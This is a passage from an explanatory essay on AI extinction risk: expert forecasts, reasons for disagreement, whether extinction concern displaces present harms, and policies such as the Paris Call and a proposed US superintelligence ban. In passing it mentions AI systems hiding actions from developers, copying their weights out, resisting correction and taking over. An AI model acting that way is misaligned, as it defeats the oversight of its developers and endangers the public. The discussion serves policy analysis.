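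Hubinger's estimate is far above the panel's. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger may know things that outsiders don't, because companies have stronger models than the ones they release. He also works among people who share his concerns, and he chose the job because of those concerns. His remark about having no plan deserves more weight than his estimate, because it describes the current state of work he supervises and is an awkward thing for an employee to say about a company preparing to go public.

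On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and nobody outside the companies can test those models. But fear of releasing a particular model is more informative than a p(doom), because it is based on how a real system behaved in tests.

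### When might superintelligence arrive?

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which should come before superintelligence. Definitions and dates both vary. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the typical respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their even-odds date for automating every occupation was 69 years later, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is difficult to see how both answers could be right.

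The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI roughly as affordable AI that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The 2050 date is a little misleading because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039.

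These forecasts may already be out of date. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take people about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached just over three hours on this measure. In an earlier survey by the institute, a quarter of experts gave no more than a 30 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

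Progress in mathematics was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought forward his AI forecasts that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof, while business strategies and new drugs are harder to check.

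Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate that Patel published on November 27, expects a longer wait. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, but he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is about two years away.

People who expected superintelligence soon have also given dates that proved embarrassing. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, misaligned superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario described one plausible future, but many readers took it as a prediction, and they will know within 13 months whether it came true.

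The panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. Someone who accepts Patel's dates should therefore use the panel's 10 percent estimate rather than its 2 percent, even if they agree with the experts about everything except timing.

### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree partly about what kind of thing AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by Severin Field, found that AI experts tend to see it either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Many knew little about the arguments for the second view, and only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were generally the least familiar with such ideas.

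One interpretation is that the arguments are convincing and most experts haven't encountered them. Another is that people who already fear AI are more likely to seek out the arguments. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of experts and compare how the two halves' estimates change.

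Experts in the Delphi study were similarly divided over misalignment. Some argued that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects the values people put into it. Others thought failures were unlikely but would quickly become catastrophic if they happened. Even after reading one another's reasons, the experts disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes were.

Estimates also differ because people reason from different starting points. Some start with history, in which predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, so they want a great deal of evidence before putting the risk above 1 percent. Others reason that humans control the Earth mainly because they are cleverer than other animals, and that machines more capable than people might therefore take control. Both starting points are reasonable, and there is no agreed way to combine them.

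### Can anyone check these forecasts?

Nobody can test forecasts of extinction the way they test weather forecasts, by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain. No one would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. The tournament's experts gave a 97 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 99.6 percent, so survival would be only about 3 percent more likely if the superforecasters were right. The organizers also could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought but could also reward a shared mistake.

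Surveys are useful for finding out whether informed people consider a danger negligible, and a large share of them don't consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible. But surveys can't reliably distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk.

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Within a few years, recorded losses will show which forecasters predicted misuse well. Loss of control has no comparable annual figure, so forecasts of it cannot be checked in the same way.

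## Whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harm

Some critics think that forecasts of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing to people. Others worry that a government busy with present harms will have nothing ready to prevent extinction. Both complaints assume that attending to one problem leaves less for the other. This is clearly true of money in a budget, but it is less obvious that people have a fixed amount of concern.

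### The two complaints

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued against focusing on extinction. The essay appeared soon after the statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Richards and colleagues consider a rogue superintelligence very unlikely to kill everyone, whereas surveillance, disinformation and military misuse are already problems. They argue that a dramatic danger can crowd out ordinary ones, because legislatures can pass only a limited number of laws a year and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. They also point out that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, but societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is improbable.

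Richards and colleagues want research on existential risk to continue, but to rank below work on known harms. They also claim that putting existential risk first may get in the way of dealing with present harms, but not the reverse. This is hard to accept, because if attention is finite, time spent on facial recognition leaves less time for loss of control. Their best reason is that some work on present problems, such as protecting people from manipulation by AI, would also help against a superintelligence. But checking hiring software for racial bias would not reveal whether an agent was hiding its actions from its developers. They also expect people to notice in advance if the danger becomes serious, but OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue.

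A more hostile version of the complaint is that talk of extinction serves AI companies by making their products sound powerful and keeping regulators busy with hypothetical problems. Richards and colleagues do not say this and think most people who raise the alarm are sincere. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said in September 2026 that the American safety debate had been a cover for other companies' "negligence", according to Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026). Mistral competes with those companies, so he also has an interest in how the debate is seen.

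Swoboda and colleagues doubt that fear of extinction caused the investment boom, because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the boom and the fear. They also note that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms, because these damage their brands. But they accept that executives who oppose regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

In 2023 the journal Nature told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both, and that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. People insure their houses against fire on the same principle. Safeguards take years to develop, so it may be too late to start on them once loss of control has been observed.

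Dismissing extinction risk doesn't guarantee more attention to present harms. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, speakers at the 2025 summit called existential risk science fiction from the opening address onwards, but there was little discussion of current harms either. The announcements were about investment, including €109 billion in private money for France. Enthusiasm for AI may draw more attention away from both concerns than either draws from the other, although one summit is weak evidence.

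### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about existential risk displaces public concern about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants in the three main groups read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

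Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter, though not every study asked all three questions. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not lower the corresponding ratings for immediate harms, and in the first study they raised those ratings slightly. In the third study, all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

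In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third study, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

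A more basic limit of the experiment is that people can give every danger the highest rating, while legislators have limited time to divide among bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing years of news coverage.

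A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from the experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A better test of the claim about institutions would track budgets, staff time and legislation before and after a surge of interest in extinction risk.

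Some evidence also suggests that extinction does not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when the subject is closer to people's daily lives, such as jobs or mental health. A topic that most people would rather not think about is unlikely to displace their other worries, though it could still have a large effect on a few officials or donors.

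### The case for putting extinction first

Even if the two concerns don't compete in people's minds, governments and donors still have to divide their money between them. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would prevent all the lives that might follow.

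Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, puts numbers on this idea. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

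10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. This is Bostrom's cautious estimate, which leaves out space travel and digital minds. He concludes that people acting for humanity as a whole should usually try to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, though he offers this only as a rule of thumb.

The calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their values can be added together. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead defends the argument but says it depends heavily on the answers to a few ethical questions, such as whether it matters that people exist in the future at all.

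Present harms can still matter under Bostrom's rule because, on the accumulative view of risk, they could make a permanent loss more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar argument. But under the rule, preventing these harms matters mainly because it reduces the chance of a permanent loss, and many people will find that cold.

### Three replies

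David Thorstad argues in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) that such estimates ignore the risk of extinction in later centuries. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect to last roughly ten more centuries rather than ten million. At a billion lives per century, that is about 10¹⁰ future lives, so lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves about 100 lives instead of 100 million.

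Bostrom's figure requires the risk to fall below about one in ten million per century and stay there. Some people expect this, perhaps because they think a well-behaved superintelligence would protect humanity from everything else. That is possible, but it is another large assumption. The reply also implies, oddly, that the more dangerous one thinks every century will be, the less there is to gain from surviving this one.

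The second reply concerns tiny probabilities. Suppose an official can either save a million people for certain or take a one-in-100-million chance of securing 10¹⁶ future lives. On Bostrom's figures, the gamble's expected value is a hundred times as many lives, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is to exist. Bostrom's numbers are finite, so the comparison isn't exact, but many people would still refuse the gamble. No one could measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the risk either, or be confident that a given policy lowers the risk rather than raising it.

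This is a good objection to relying on minute changes in risk, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is minute. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Bostrom also warns against trusting very low estimates. If someone estimates a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the estimate is wrong and the true risk is 10 percent, the overall risk is about one in a thousand.

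The third reply is that nobody needs to count future generations to justify action. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). For example, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance that all 340 million Americans die would save 340,000 lives on average. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a government should be willing to spend over $3 trillion on this reduction. The hard part is finding a policy that would achieve it.

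Counting only present people does change the comparison between misuse and loss of control. The cyberattack and the AI takeover in the earlier example had the same expected death toll. Someone who cares only about people alive today should consider them equally bad, while Bostrom would consider the takeover far worse because humanity is much less likely to recover from it. People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger deserves more money.

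### Which measures help with both?

The choice matters less if the same measures reduce both dangers, and several of them do:

| Measure | Misuse in war and cyberattack | Loss of control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Makes it harder for faulty or hacked software to start a war | Denies an AI system one direct route to weapons | People may trust false information |
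| Security for powerful models | Keeps thieves from removing safeguards | Can stop a model from copying itself out | An AI system already inside may have access |
| Incident reporting | Warns others about new methods of attack | Reveals misbehaviour while it is easy to stop | Companies must notice the incident first |
| Paris Call | Shared testing for cyber and weapons risks | Shared testing for loss of control, and ways to shut models down | Voluntary, with no common risk limits |
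| US ban on superintelligence | Little effect on existing tools beyond the powers of a new agency | Prevents the main danger if it works worldwide | Other countries might not join |

Human control of nuclear launch has the widest support. Richards and colleagues oppose making extinction a priority, but they think everyone can agree on this measure. Ashby points out in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that no international agreement on AI in nuclear weapons covers every nuclear-armed country. The pledges described earlier are worth extending, but they do not cover pathogens or cyberattacks.

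Security helps with both dangers only if companies also guard against their own AI systems. A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works against both thieves and escaping models. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and only a gigabyte a day can leave, copying them out would take nearly three years. But a company with millions of customers has to send out much more than that, so it would need a separate, closely watched channel for the model's answers.

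Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of these measures. For example, a rule requiring OpenAI to tell Australia's government about the Medicare breach within days instead of months would have cost the company very little.

### The Paris Call and the proposed American ban

France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments and companies to a common framework for testing the most advanced models. It mentions "dangerous misuse" and "loss of control" in the same sentence, which is weak evidence that officials can address both at once. Developers also promised ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, and policymakers promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

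The list of signatories has changed. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) named six governments and ten companies and left the list open to others. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

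The promises are sensible but vague. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate", and nobody agreed on a level of risk at which a company must stop. The signatories only recognized the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents.

The American proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders and Casar, is much stricter. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, because a ban in one country would leave others free to build it.

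Their definition of superintelligence is far broader than the usual one. It covers systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some systems already on sale arguably meet that description. The definition also covers any system that could plan how to disempower humanity and carry out the plan. A narrower definition would be easier to defend, but companies could then argue that each new model fell just short of it.

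The ban is mainly a measure against loss of control, though it would also help prevent the most extreme misuse. If nobody had built a superintelligence, a dictator could not use one to seize power, and a cult could not use one to find Nielsen's recipe for ruin. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorized cyberattacks, from less advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on even weaker rules. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill.

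### Where the aims conflict

The two concerns conflict most clearly over the open release of a model's weights. Researchers can study an open model without asking its maker's permission, and a small company can use it to find flaws in its own software, but attackers can also use it and strip out its safeguards. Richards and colleagues worry that limits on open release, adopted for fear of rogue AI, would make the industry less transparent and strengthen monopolies. The Paris Call's signatories acknowledge both sides without choosing between them. Their promise to shut models down can't apply to copies on other people's computers.

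Whether to publish a model probably depends on what it can do. Publishing one that adds little to what attackers already have does more good than harm. The case for publishing is much weaker if the model could run a cyberattack by itself or resist correction, because nobody could take it back if testing had missed something. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, keeps some of the benefit, but the company then decides who counts as a defender.

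Limiting access to a powerful model makes it harder to steal, but outside investigators need access to find out whether it misbehaves. Detailed incident reports can teach attackers new methods. Companies could give investigators access on secure premises and delay publishing technical details, but they shouldn't be able to use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings.

Military competition is harder to manage. A government that fears a rival's AI weapons has reason to want better models quickly, which leaves developers less time to test them. The government may also replace a supplier that sets conditions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But slowing down is also dangerous, because a country that stops improving its models might have to defend its hospitals and power grid against attackers with better ones.

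A pause that both sides could verify would ease this conflict, since neither would have to choose between falling behind and releasing systems it doesn't understand. The pause would have to include the United States and China, neither of which has signed even the Paris Call.
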